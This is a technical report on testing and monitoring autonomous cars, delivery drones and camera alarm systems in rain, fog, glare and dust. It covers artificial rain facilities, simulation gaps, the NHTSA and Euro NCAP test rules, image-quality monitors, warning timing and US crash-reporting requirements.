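Engineers can estimate what share of future failures will come from conditions they have not yet found. Suppose they trace 200 test failures to their triggering conditions, and 30 of those conditions appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of that share is about 30/200, or 15%. If nearly every condition has appeared several times, they have probably found almost all of them. But the estimate holds only for the kind of driving that produced it, so engineers could not use a summer of tests in Phoenix to estimate how many conditions a Detroit winter might add.

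Engineers can find some triggering conditions by analysis, without any driving. Cameras and lidar cannot measure the depth of muddy water, so an engineer who reviewed each sensor's limits could have identified flooded roads as one such condition.

### Design domains with numbers

Testers can check the limits of a design domain only if those limits are defined. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 34502 and ISO 34503 require tests to specify the road, traffic and environmental conditions, including weather, visibility and the road surface.

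A measurable domain might permit rain of up to 10 mm an hour, visibility of at least 150 m and standing water up to 5 cm deep. To limit glare, it might require the sun to be more than 15 degrees above the horizon or more than 25 degrees to the side of the car's path. Testers can then try 9, 10 and 12 mm of rain an hour, and look up when the sun will be near these limits on a particular road. Waymo's domain in California includes "all" rain and fog, so testers have no specified worst case to reach.

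A strict numerical limit on rain would force a taxi service to stop more often, and the car or its operator would have to measure the rain to know when the limit applies. Rain rate alone also doesn't fully describe the rain.

### Artificial rain

Test tracks and climate chambers expose real sensors to real water on demand, which neither road driving nor simulation can do, but it is hard to produce the intended rain. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from the ROADVIEW research project, which checked the settings of two European facilities. At the outdoor track CARISSMA, a setting of 10 mm an hour produced about 8.7 mm, but a setting of 50 mm produced only 31.2 mm. At the PAVIN fog and rain platform, settings of 17 and 175 mm produced about 19 and 139 mm. A developer who relied on the setting could therefore believe that a car had passed a test in much heavier rain than fell.

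Artificial rain can also vary within a single lane. Xia and colleagues took measurements at 45 points in an area of artificial rain 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long. At the same setting, average rainfall along different paths through the area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm an hour. They also compared the artificial rain with about 10,000 samples of real rain and found that it contained too many small, slow drops.

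This matters because rain rate measures the volume of water that lands, while a lidar pulse meets the drops in the air. For drops of diameter d falling at speed v, the rain rate is proportional to d³v times the number of drops in the air. The area that blocks light is proportional to d² times that number. The blocked area at a given rain rate is therefore proportional to

d² / (d³v) = 1 / (dv).

At the same rain rate, drops that are half as wide and fall half as fast block about four times as much light. Artificial rain may therefore block more light than natural rain at the labelled rate because its drops are too small, but it may also block less because less water falls than labelled. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

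The heaviest rain was not the best test either, because the two wettest paths had the least realistic drops. On those paths, a lidar's readings from a dummy 20 m away were near or below the low end of those in comparable real rain. On the path with the most realistic drops, the lidar recorded too many points on the dummy. Xia and colleagues recommended two paths that were moderately good by every measure. They used their lidar results to help choose those paths, so a separate test with another sensor would make the recommendation more convincing.

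They also describe an earlier experiment in which a lidar lost points on its target as the rain increased but recovered some at 120 mm an hour. The apparent recovery came from a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and where they fell. A developer who tested only at that setting would have got a result that overstated the lidar's performance in rain.

### Simulated weather and recorded images

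Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of conditions overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, but Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways it can mislead. If simulated conditions are easier than real ones, the results give false confidence, because failures that would happen on the road never appear in the test. A simulator with unrealistic defects raises false alarms, and engineers spend time fixing problems that no customer would meet.

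Tests with artificial fog and darkness may give false confidence. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on ordinary street images to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They compared each model's score on images with artificial effects to its score on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog. A correlation of 1 would mean that the artificial scores predicted the real ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

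| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 effects | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models' scores in artificial snow account for 75% of the variation in their scores in real snow (the square of the correlation), but for fog the figure is only 12%. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness effect lightens images instead of darkening them.

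Artificial frost predicted models' performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The high correlations may partly reflect how robust each model is in general, rather than how closely an effect resembles the weather. If so, artificial effects can help a developer choose between models but are a poor way to find out how a chosen model behaves in fog.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial effects can reliably replace real ones for comparing models, and that researchers need not go out to photograph bad weather. The second claim goes too far, because a test with artificial effects can rank models correctly and still overstate how well they perform. If three models scored 80, 70 and 60 in artificial fog and 40, 30 and 20 in real fog, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but every model would score 40 points lower in real fog. The 15 effects also include neither rain nor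 sun glare, so the study provides no direct evidence about the condition in the Arizona crash.

Newer tools edit photographs more convincingly, but they can change what is in the picture. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) sorts failed attempts to add weather or darkness by what went wrong. Almost all the fog failures simply looked unrealistic, and only 10% altered the content of the scene, compared with 28% of the snow failures. If an edit paints over a pedestrian, the test will count a miss when the detector doesn't find them.

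Physics-based fog simulation should work better than adding a uniform haze, because it can make distant objects fainter than near ones. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes one such method and finds that detectors trained on a mixture of fog densities did about as well as those trained on a third more images with a single density. This is useful for training, where real images can later correct the model's errors. A release test in simulated fog has no such correction unless the developer also tests in real fog.

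Every dataset also leaves some abilities untested. The synthetic images in *FogDrive* have calibrated fog densities, but the first version has no labels for pedestrians or two-wheelers, so a car could do very well on it without being tested on whether it detects a cyclist in fog. The paper cautions that results need checking against real measurements before anyone applies them to real fog.

A fixed set of images, like the replays described earlier, cannot respond to the car's actions. Testing the car's decisions requires a closed-loop simulator, which updates the scene after each action. But Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality, and only 61 (26%) reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data quality together with the car's behaviour or the safety outcome. Researchers therefore often know that a simulated image looks right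 but not whether the car would respond to it as it would on the road.

### What official tests include

Official tests could in principle force manufacturers to deal with conditions they would otherwise skip, but darkness is the main one the tests now cover.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amends a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The standard's tests exclude rain, snow, fog and smoke, and driving towards or away from a low sun.

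In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for the automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Morrison's reason is fair if manufacturers cannot yet meet the standard without frequent false braking, but buyers would wait longer for cars that must pass the standard's only poor-visibility test.

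Euro NCAP rates new cars for European buyers. Its protocol *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) gives points for "robustness layers", variations on the standard tests that include rain, fog, dirt on the sensors and low sun. But the track tests take place in dry weather, with visibility above 1 km and, by day, light of more than 2,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day. Testers are not allowed to drive towards or away from direct sun.

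| Condition | US emergency-braking standard | Euro NCAP, frontal collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road in daylight | Track test | Track test |
| Pedestrian in the dark | Track test | Track test |
| Glare from headlamps | No separate test | Manufacturer's data, with an optional track test |
| Low sun | Excluded | Manufacturer's data |
| Rain or fog | Excluded | Manufacturer's data |
| Standing water | No test | No test |

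For weather and sun glare, a manufacturer has to show from real driving that the function can still detect and classify objects, but not that the car stops in time. A companion document, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), describes how to check some of the other claims. It has two set-ups for glare, both at night with a pedestrian in front of the headlamps of a stationary car facing the test car, and none for sun, rain or fog. The robustness layers together are worth 6 of the protocol's 60 points, so a car can score very well without any of them.

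Euro NCAP has a good reason to test in clear weather, because two laboratories have to get the same result for the same car. The measurements of artificial rain suggest that this would be hard in a downpour. Data from customers' cars cover real weather that no track can produce, but the manufacturer gathers the data and has an interest in the results. Low sun seems the easiest condition to add to track tests because the sun's position is predictable to the minute, although clouds and haze would still vary.

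UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, relies more on the manufacturer's documents. The manufacturer declares the conditions in which the system works and explains how it detects and compensates for weather that shortens its detection range. The approval authority examines that explanation and runs track and road tests, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a density of fog or rate of rain. The UN's more general method for assessing automated driving (NATM) combines simulation with tests on tracks and public roads. This approach suits systems designed for different conditions, but it makes their results hard to compare. None of these tests applies to drones or school cameras.

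### A model test sheet

NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla contains the most useful list of what a poor-visibility test should measure. The agency asked how far away FSD can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. It wanted each figure for clear, well-lit conditions and for fog, smoke and glare, along with the fog density or visibility range.

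Classification distance can be turned directly into a speed limit. A car with a one-second delay that brakes at 7 m/s² needs v + v²/14 metres to stop from v metres per second. Setting this equal to the classification distance d gives the highest safe speed:

v = 7 · (√(1 + 2d/7) − 1).

The distances below are invented, and the speeds are rounded down to the nearest 5 mph.

| Condition | Detection distance | Classification distance | Highest safe speed |
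|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and well lit | 180 m | 150 m | 85 mph |
| Fog, visibility 100 m | 60 m | 50 m | 45 mph |
| Smoke | 90 m | 70 m | 55 mph |
| Sun 10° above the road ahead | 50 m | 30 m | 30 mph |

A regulator could compare the last column with the speeds the car actually drives in each condition. If this imaginary car kept driving 65 mph into the sun, the regulator would see the danger on the sheet before anyone crashed.

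Detection and classification need separate columns because software may detect an object but ignore it until it has classified it. Errors in relative speed also matter. If a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 29 m/s and the software underestimates the closing speed by 20%, it will calculate a stopping distance of 62 m when the car needs 89 m.

The sheet includes smoke but omits rain, darkness and airborne dust, even though dust is one of the conditions NHTSA is investigating. A maximum distance could be the best result from many attempts, so a better measure would be the distance by which the system has classified the object in, say, 99 out of 100 runs. The figures describe only perception, so the sheet also needs a column for what the car did next. NHTSA covers part of this elsewhere in the letter by asking about braking, steering and the timing of alerts.

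If Tesla has no such figures, the agency lets it supply comparable test data or, failing that, explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions. If Tesla could only offer an explanation, that would mean the company had sold the system without measuring how far it sees in fog.

### Where the tests fell short

It is hard to test every combination of conditions, but this excuses missing a strange combination more than it excuses most of the failures in this report. Tesla had software for detecting poor camera images from 2021, Waymo's cars had already got stuck in floodwater, and Amazon had advertised flight in light rain. The companies have not published full records of their tests, so the most likely testing gaps in the table are inferred from how each system failed.

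| Case | Likely gap | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas in glare, fog and dust | Missing condition, or an untested change of sensors | A stationary car at highway speed in each condition, with the alert timed |
| Waymo in Salado Creek | Decision left out | A flooded lane at 40 mph, which the car passes only by stopping |
| Waymos in San Francisco fog | Decision left out | Several cars entering dense fog on the same street |
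| Amazon drones in Oregon | Untested update | A landing through rain with the new software |
| Amazon drones near Phoenix | Missing condition | A package drop over dry, dusty ground |
| Omnilert at Kenwood High School | Decision left out | A drill with a false alert that reviewers then cancel |

The Tesla diagnosis is the least certain. The counts of fog, glare and dust images that NHTSA requested would help settle it. If there were only 30 dusty test images, for instance, and no misses among them, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10% by the 3/n rule. NHTSA also asked for any reduced-visibility tests that Tesla ran before or after it dropped radar. If Tesla ran none, the main gap was that it did not repeat old tests after a major change.

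Engineers call a fault that appears after an update a regression, and they look for it by rerunning earlier tests on the new version. NHTSA noticed that Tesla's internal documents often use the word as a measure, and asked Tesla to define it. Rerunning tests is easy in simulation, but it catches faults only in conditions that the old tests covered. Repeating Amazon's published water tests after the MK30 update would probably have missed the false altitude.

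Finding the fault behind the flood recall required a different kind of test, because the car had detected the water and would have passed a perception test just as the danger began. The Kenwood failure also required a different test, since the reviewers correctly cancelled the alert and the police came anyway. A school could rehearse that sequence in an afternoon, with the principal opening the alert on a phone, as she did that night.

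## Can a system notice that it no longer sees well enough?

Software can often detect that an image is blurred, washed out or partly blocked, but detecting that a pedestrian is missing from the output is harder. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* that another sensor can check a false detection, but a missed object goes unnoticed. The system therefore has to use indirect signs to detect that its vision has degraded, and do so early enough for the driver or the software to act.

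### Measuring the image

The simplest monitors measure the image itself. Blur softens edges, glare leaves many pixels at their maximum value, and dirt on the lens makes a patch that stays still while the scene moves.

Kees and colleagues computed twelve such measures, including sharpness, contrast and the share of overexposed pixels. A small model learned which combinations of values were common in a pedestrian detector's training images. When a new image had an unusual combination, the software lowered the detector's confidence threshold so that it also reported less certain detections. The average share of pedestrians found per image rose from 42.8% to 47.4%, while the share of detections that were correct fell only from 99.6% to 98.4%. This is a good trade-off, but the detector still missed, on average, more than half of the pedestrians in each image.

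Measures of the whole image can miss a small obstruction, since a splash of mud may hide a cyclist without changing the average brightness much. In road tests for *VALISENS* (2025), a detector's accuracy score fell from 0.65 with a clear lens to 0.54 and 0.28 with two impaired lenses, one broken and the other partly covered by a leaf. Software can learn to locate dirt from labelled pictures, but *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that people disagree about how badly the same dirt blocks the view.

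Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a monitor to estimate the severity of twelve effects, including fog, rain, glare and a blocked lens. It combines them into a health score:

H = Π (1 − s_i)^(w_i).

Here s_i is the severity of effect i, from 0 to 1, and w_i is its risk weight. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one severe effect is enough to lower the score.

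Aher added each effect to road images in steps and noted when H fell below 0.8 and when a standard detector lost 20% of its accuracy score. Seven effects caused that loss, and in each case H fell below 0.8 first, by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. Three common measures of image quality gave no advance warning.

The lead in seconds depends on how suddenly the condition sets in. For fog, the lead was 0.5, or half the range from no fog to full severity. At 65 mph, that is 86 seconds (2.5 km) if the fog thickens over 5 km, but 1.7 seconds (50 m) if the car enters a dense bank whose edge is 100 m deep.

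The monitor also gave warnings for the other five effects, including glare, although the detector lost less than 20% of its score under each of them, even at full severity. With glare's weight of 1.65, H falls below 0.8 at a severity of only about 0.13. This suggests that the monitor would often warn a driver when the detector was still working. The glare was artificial, however, so the result doesn't show that real low sun is harmless.

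### Comparing sensors

A disagreement between radar and camera can reveal a failure that is not obvious in the image, but only if at least one sensor detects the object.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects from a public driving dataset.

| Found by | All distances | Beyond 50 m |
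|---|---|---|
| Both | 37.8% | 19.1% |
| Camera only | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Lidar only | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| Neither | 31.2% | 58.3% |

The camera detector missed 53.6% of all objects. The lidar detector found 42% of those, but only 24% of the ones beyond 50 m. The two detectors tend to miss the same things. Both missed the same 31% of objects, but if their errors were independent, that share would be 21%, the product of the camera's miss rate (0.536) and the lidar's (0.398). These are not failure rates for bad weather, and a labelled object may be partly hidden.

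Disagreement between sensors also does not show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which is mainly about attacks, suggests forecasting the scene from earlier frames and comparing each sensor's output with the forecast. If the camera's output suddenly differs from the forecast but the radar's does not, the camera is probably at fault. This should work better for sudden glare than for fog that thickens slowly, because in slow fog the forecast would degrade along with the image.

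A system needs to check for missing data separately from abnormal data. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes a system that estimates its position with lidar and switches to radar in dense smoke. A learned monitor detects abnormal lidar readings, while a timer rejects readings more than 1.5 seconds old. A car at 65 mph would travel 44 m in that time, so a highway version would need a shorter limit.

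### The detector's own confidence

A detector's confidence scores may not reveal poor visibility. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, trained only on clear daytime pictures, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One detector, YOLO11m, found 55% of people by day and 36% at night. Yet the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was slightly smaller at night, at 1.4 percentage points compared with 2.1 by day.

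So the scores became slightly more trustworthy as the detector missed more people. This can happen because the comparison covers only the objects a detector reports. A detector could miss nine pedestrians out of ten and still have perfect confidence scores, as long as it was right about 90% of the objects it reported with 90% confidence. The night pictures came from a different dataset, so darkness may not explain the whole drop in detection. Other detectors have less trustworthy scores. For one called DETR, the gap was 44 points by day and 58 at night.

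Aher found that a detector's average confidence followed its accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but that it gave no warning before the detector failed. Engineers can also run several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, but models trained on the same clear-weather pictures are likely to miss some of the same people.

### Unfamiliar images

A monitor can learn what the training images look like and flag images that look different. It needs no examples of fog or dust, so it can help with conditions nobody thought to list. But detectors also fail on familiar images, such as when one pedestrian partly hides another.

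*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether such monitors could reject pictures in which a detector had missed someone. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. In the pictures that three standard monitors accepted, it found between 65.1% and 65.5%, so rejecting unfamiliar pictures barely helped.

They then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's misses. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects the picture if the two do not match. In the accepted pictures, the detector found 84.5% of people. The gain was much smaller on pictures of rain, snow and fog, where the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. A monitor that predicts misses therefore also needs examples from bad weather.

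Unfamiliarity seems to be a better sign of a damaged image than of a missed person. In Aher's comparison, a monitor trained only on clear images warned before the detector failed, but its lead was 0.19 on the severity scale instead of 0.47.

### Weather data from outside

Weather services, roadside sensors and sun tables keep working when a vehicle's own sensors fail. They can also identify conditions that are hard to tell apart in camera images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that its camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog.

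Low sun is the easiest condition to predict. Suppose a taxi operator avoids roads that point within 25 degrees of the sun when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. At a latitude of 40 degrees, around the equinox, this period lasts about 1.3 hours after sunrise and again before sunset. During those hours the rule excludes about one road direction in seven (50 of 360 degrees), so the operator could reroute many trips. On cloudy days the detours would be unnecessary.

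Fog and cloudbursts are more local. If a weather station reports every five minutes, a storm moving at 50 km/h covers about 4 km between reports. In Atlanta, the flood that stranded a Waymo came before any official alert. An operator can restrict service earlier and over a wider area, but will then stop more often in harmless weather.

Visibility limits for aircraft have a different weakness, because how far a person can see does not show whether a lidar can measure height through light rain or a wet cover. US rules for small commercial drones generally require visibility of at least 3 miles, which should keep them out of fog. The official record for one of the Amazon crashes in Oregon lists conditions good enough to fly by sight, so such a limit would not have grounded that drone. It also would not have helped Ingenuity, which crashed in clear air.

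### The time budget of a warning

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to state how long each step of a warning takes:

- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage
- from recognition until the alert
- from the alert until the system disengages.

The agency also wanted to know whether the car brakes or steers before disengaging, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Improving the alert cannot help in those conditions.

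Tesla has not published these times, so the table uses assumed ones. It shows how far a car travels from the point where fog or glare comes into view until it stops, if the driver brakes at 7 m/s². The figures are rounded.

| Step | Time | 65 mph | 45 mph | 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the condition | 1 s | 29 m | 20 m | 11 m |
| Deciding and giving the alert | 0.5 s | 15 m | 10 m | 6 m |
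| Driver's response | 2.5 s | 73 m | 50 m | 28 m |
| Braking | depends on speed | 60 m | 29 m | 9 m |
| Total | | 176 m | 109 m | 53 m |

At 65 mph, the car covers more distance while the driver responds than while it brakes. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², braking takes 105 m and the total stopping distance rises to 221 m. A driver looking at a phone might need five seconds to respond, which would add 73 m.

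Suppose the fog or glare hides a stationary vehicle, and the driver brakes in response to the alert. If the alert comes two seconds before the car would reach the vehicle, the car hits it before the driver starts to brake. With three seconds' notice the car hits it at 57 mph, and with four seconds' at 34 mph. As calculated earlier, the driver needs about 4.6 seconds' notice to stop in time. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the alerts came "immediately before" the crash, if at all.

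The car can gain time by slowing down without waiting for the driver. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the alert, its speed falls from 29 to 24 m/s during the driver's 2.5-second response. Its total stopping distance, measured from the alert, falls from 133 m to 107 m. With four seconds' notice, or 116 m, it would stop before reaching the vehicle instead of hitting it at 34 mph.

### Warnings that come too often or too late

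A monitor that judges single images raises far too many false alarms. Zimmermann and colleagues set theirs to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had not missed anyone. If a car checked ten images a second and the errors were independent, it would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. The monitor therefore has to combine evidence from several frames, which delays the warning.

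*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats a similar problem, recognising unfamiliar traffic, as the detection of a change at an unknown time. For the best methods of this kind, a standard approximation gives the delay in frames as

delay ≈ ln(T) / I,

where T is the average number of frames between false alarms and I measures how strongly each frame separates the bad condition from the normal one. At ten frames a second, one false alarm an hour means T = 36,000. If I is 0.5, the delay is about 21 frames, or 2.1 seconds. Reducing false alarms to one in 1,000 hours raises the delay to 3.5 seconds.

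Waiting 1.4 seconds longer, during which a car at 65 mph travels 40 m, makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. The delay would be well worth it if the view fades over several kilometres, but it could cause a crash at the edge of a fog bank. Doubling I, the strength of the evidence, halves the delay in both cases. Real delays would be longer than the formula suggests because successive frames are similar.

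Taylor and colleagues measured the same trade-off for individual objects. With a confidence threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. To keep misses within 20%, they had to accept 43 to 117 false detections per image, which is too many for driving software to brake for.

They propose that the developer first decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Call this number λ. If an apparent object is real with probability p, ignoring it has an expected cost of λp, and reporting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The software should therefore report the object whenever

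p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm when the probability of a problem exceeds 5%. This rule makes the trade-off between misses and false alarms explicit, but it needs reliable probabilities, which are hard to obtain in weather that is rare in the training data.

The best response also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Slowing from 65 to 55 mph adds only ten seconds per mile, so a car can do it on weak evidence. A loud alarm should need stronger evidence, because drivers may learn to ignore it. Aher suggests a similar sequence. When the camera's health score is moderately low, the car would increase its following distance or check the camera against other sensors. If the score fell further, the car would alert the driver, hand over control or stop safely.

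### What each system can do after a warning

A warning is useful only if the system has a safe way to respond, and the options differ widely.

| System | Fallback | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised car | Slow down, alert the driver and hand over control | The driver responds too late |
| Driverless car | Slow down, leave the traffic lane and stop | It stops in traffic or loses its view before it can pull over |
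| Drone | Switch to other sensors, then return or land | It lands with a wrong height or speed |
| Alarm system | Mark the camera as unreliable and ask a person to check | Nobody is watching in the meantime |

For the reasons given above, a supervised car should slow down before it hands over control. Tesla may be moving toward this. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written Chinese summary, reports that version 15 of FSD changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather.

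A driverless car has to begin its fallback while it can still see far enough to finish it. Braking gently, at 3 m/s², from 65 mph takes about ten seconds and 140 m. From 25 mph it takes about 20 m, which is one reason to slow down at the first sign of trouble. Braking harder shortens the distance but increases the risk of being hit from behind.

Stopping in the lane can also be fatal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, and nothing links these crashes to the weather.

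A drone has to keep measuring its height and speed until it is on the ground. Descending from 66 m at 3 m/s takes 22 seconds, and errors matter most in the last few seconds. If satellite navigation still works and the battery lasts, the drone can fly to a place with better visibility. The Amazon crashes suggest that a drone needs more than one kind of landing sensor.

An alarm system can report that it cannot assess the scene. In the earlier example, one hour of dusk out of ten produced 10 of every 19 false alarms, so suspending automatic alerts for that hour would remove more than half of them and a tenth of the coverage. A school would then need someone to watch the screens at dusk, when students may still be waiting outside.

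### Cameras alone or more kinds of sensor

The dispute over Tesla's removal of radar is partly about what software should do when sensors give conflicting readings. According to 试驾备忘录, Musk has argued several times that such conflicts confuse the system and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. The false radar echoes described earlier lend this argument some support. A company that uses only cameras can also concentrate on one type of data, which its customers' cars collect in large amounts.

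In the *RAF* tests described earlier, adding a camera sometimes made detection worse. But once the software learned to discount unreliable parts of the image, the camera improved detection by up to 7.4 points on a standard accuracy score. This suggests that an extra sensor does harm mainly when the software gives its data too much weight.

The best argument for adding radar is that it keeps working in fog and glare. Lidar can help too. In Cao and colleagues' data, it found many of the objects that the camera detector missed. However, a system that accepted every object reported by either the camera or lidar would also accept the false alarms from both, which those figures do not include.

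Cost is becoming a weaker objection to lidar. 试驾备忘录 reports that the price of a lidar in China has fallen to thousands of yuan and that cars selling for around 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) now have one.

Extra sensors help less when the same condition impairs several of them. Snow and ice can cover a camera, a lidar and a radar at once, and heavy rain impairs both cameras and lidar. In the real bad-weather recordings that *RAF* used, both lidar and radar sometimes returned only a few points from an object. Simulations can hide this problem. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) added weather effects to its camera and lidar data but not to its radar data, partly because no validated model of radar degradation was available. The radar data were unaffected by the simulated weather, so the results cannot show how much radar helps in heavy rain or snow.

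The case for radar seems stronger than the case against it for detecting degraded vision. Musk's objection applies when the software has to decide which sensor is right, but a car can slow down and alert the driver without deciding that. Overhead signs and bridges would still cause some false warnings. The software could reduce these by requiring the sensors to disagree for several frames, and a brief, gentle slowdown is much less dangerous than hard braking.

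Engineers could test this directly with recordings from Teslas that still used radar. They could count how often the radar detected a vehicle that the cameras missed in glare, fog or dust, and how often it reported one that was not there.

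## Which of these failures must be reported today?

Companies must report the most serious car crashes described above to a US regulator, but not most of the failures that involved no collision. For example, the main federal reporting rule covers a driverless car that scrapes a parked van but may not cover one stranded in a flood. Drones have separate rules, and no US rule requires anyone to report a false alarm from a school's gun detector.

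### The Standing General Order

NHTSA first issued the Standing General Order in 2021, and the current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies the agency names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. Car owners have no duty to report.

A crash counts if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. It also counts if the driver tried to switch the system on during that period, even if it didn't turn on. A crash therefore still counts if the driver takes over at the edge of a fog bank and hits something a few seconds later. At 65 mph, a car travels about 870 m in 30 seconds.

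The deadline depends on the outcome and on the level of automation, as NHTSA sets out in the order.

| Most serious outcome | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A tow truck removes any vehicle involved | Within five days | No report |
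| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

These periods start when the company receives notice of the crash, which may be long after it happened. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice, and the company is not allowed to wait until it has checked the facts. A robotaxi operator that hears about a minor crash on 1 March has until 15 April to report it.

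NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 cars, even though there are far more Level 2 cars. Waymo's whole fleet had 3,791 vehicles at the time of its flood recall, while the investigation of Tesla's FSD alone covers 3.2 million. Level 2 cars are expected to produce fewer reports partly because their makers don't have to report minor crashes.

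Manufacturers may also never hear about a crash. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that most Level 2 cars belong to private owners and that many send little or no crash data to the manufacturer. If two manufacturers each had 100 reportable crashes, but one learned of 90 and the other of 30, the first would appear three times as dangerous because it had better data.

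Consumer Reports (2026), a US non-profit that tests cars, gives an example from the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the investigators called. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data.

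### Weather, light and surface on the form

A company that reports a crash must describe the conditions by choosing from short lists. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) gives the choices on the form that companies used until June 2025.

| Field | Choices, besides "other" and "unknown" |
|---|---|
| Road surface | Dry; wet; snow, slush or ice |
| Lighting | Daylight; dawn or dusk; dark with street lights; dark without street lights; dark with unknown lighting |
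| Weather | Clear; cloudy; rain; snow; fog or smoke; severe wind |

The lists include neither glare nor standing water. A damp road and a road under half a metre of water are both recorded as "wet". If a car crashes while driving into a low sun under a cloudless sky, the correct entries are "clear" and either "daylight" or "dawn or dusk", so anyone counting crashes by weather will count it as a clear-weather crash.

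The current federal form is shorter, and it may no longer have a lighting field. California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025) uses the federal definitions and seems to follow the current federal form closely. It adds "dust storm" to the weather choices and has a box for a wet surface, but no entry for light.

NHTSA could still work out the sun's position from the date, time and place of a crash. Outside researchers would find this harder, because the public data include the month but not the day. At a latitude of 40 degrees, the sun's height at a given time in the early evening drops by about 9 degrees during September, so the sun could be low and dazzling at that time early in the month but already set by the end.

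The remaining source is the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. Jang used a language model to turn such narratives into structured data, including the lighting. That method works only if the company has published the narrative and mentioned the light in it. Jang's lighting categories also don't include glare, so a crash narrative that describes a blinding sun would still be classified as "daylight" or "dawn or dusk".

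### What companies can keep confidential

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. The last two are the most useful for understanding a failure in bad weather. If a company redacts both for a glare crash, the public record may show only a collision on a dry road in clear weather.

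NHTSA receives the full text, so it can still find defects, but the redactions prevent others from checking its work. The agency also cannot share the confidential parts with state governments, so Texas officials would have to get the details of a flood crash in San Antonio from the company or the police.

Under the order, companies are supposed to mark only the specific words in a narrative that they consider confidential, but some redact the whole narrative. IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by US car insurers, asked NHTSA to forbid this and questioned why the public data omit road names that other crash databases include. Consumer Reports accepted that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

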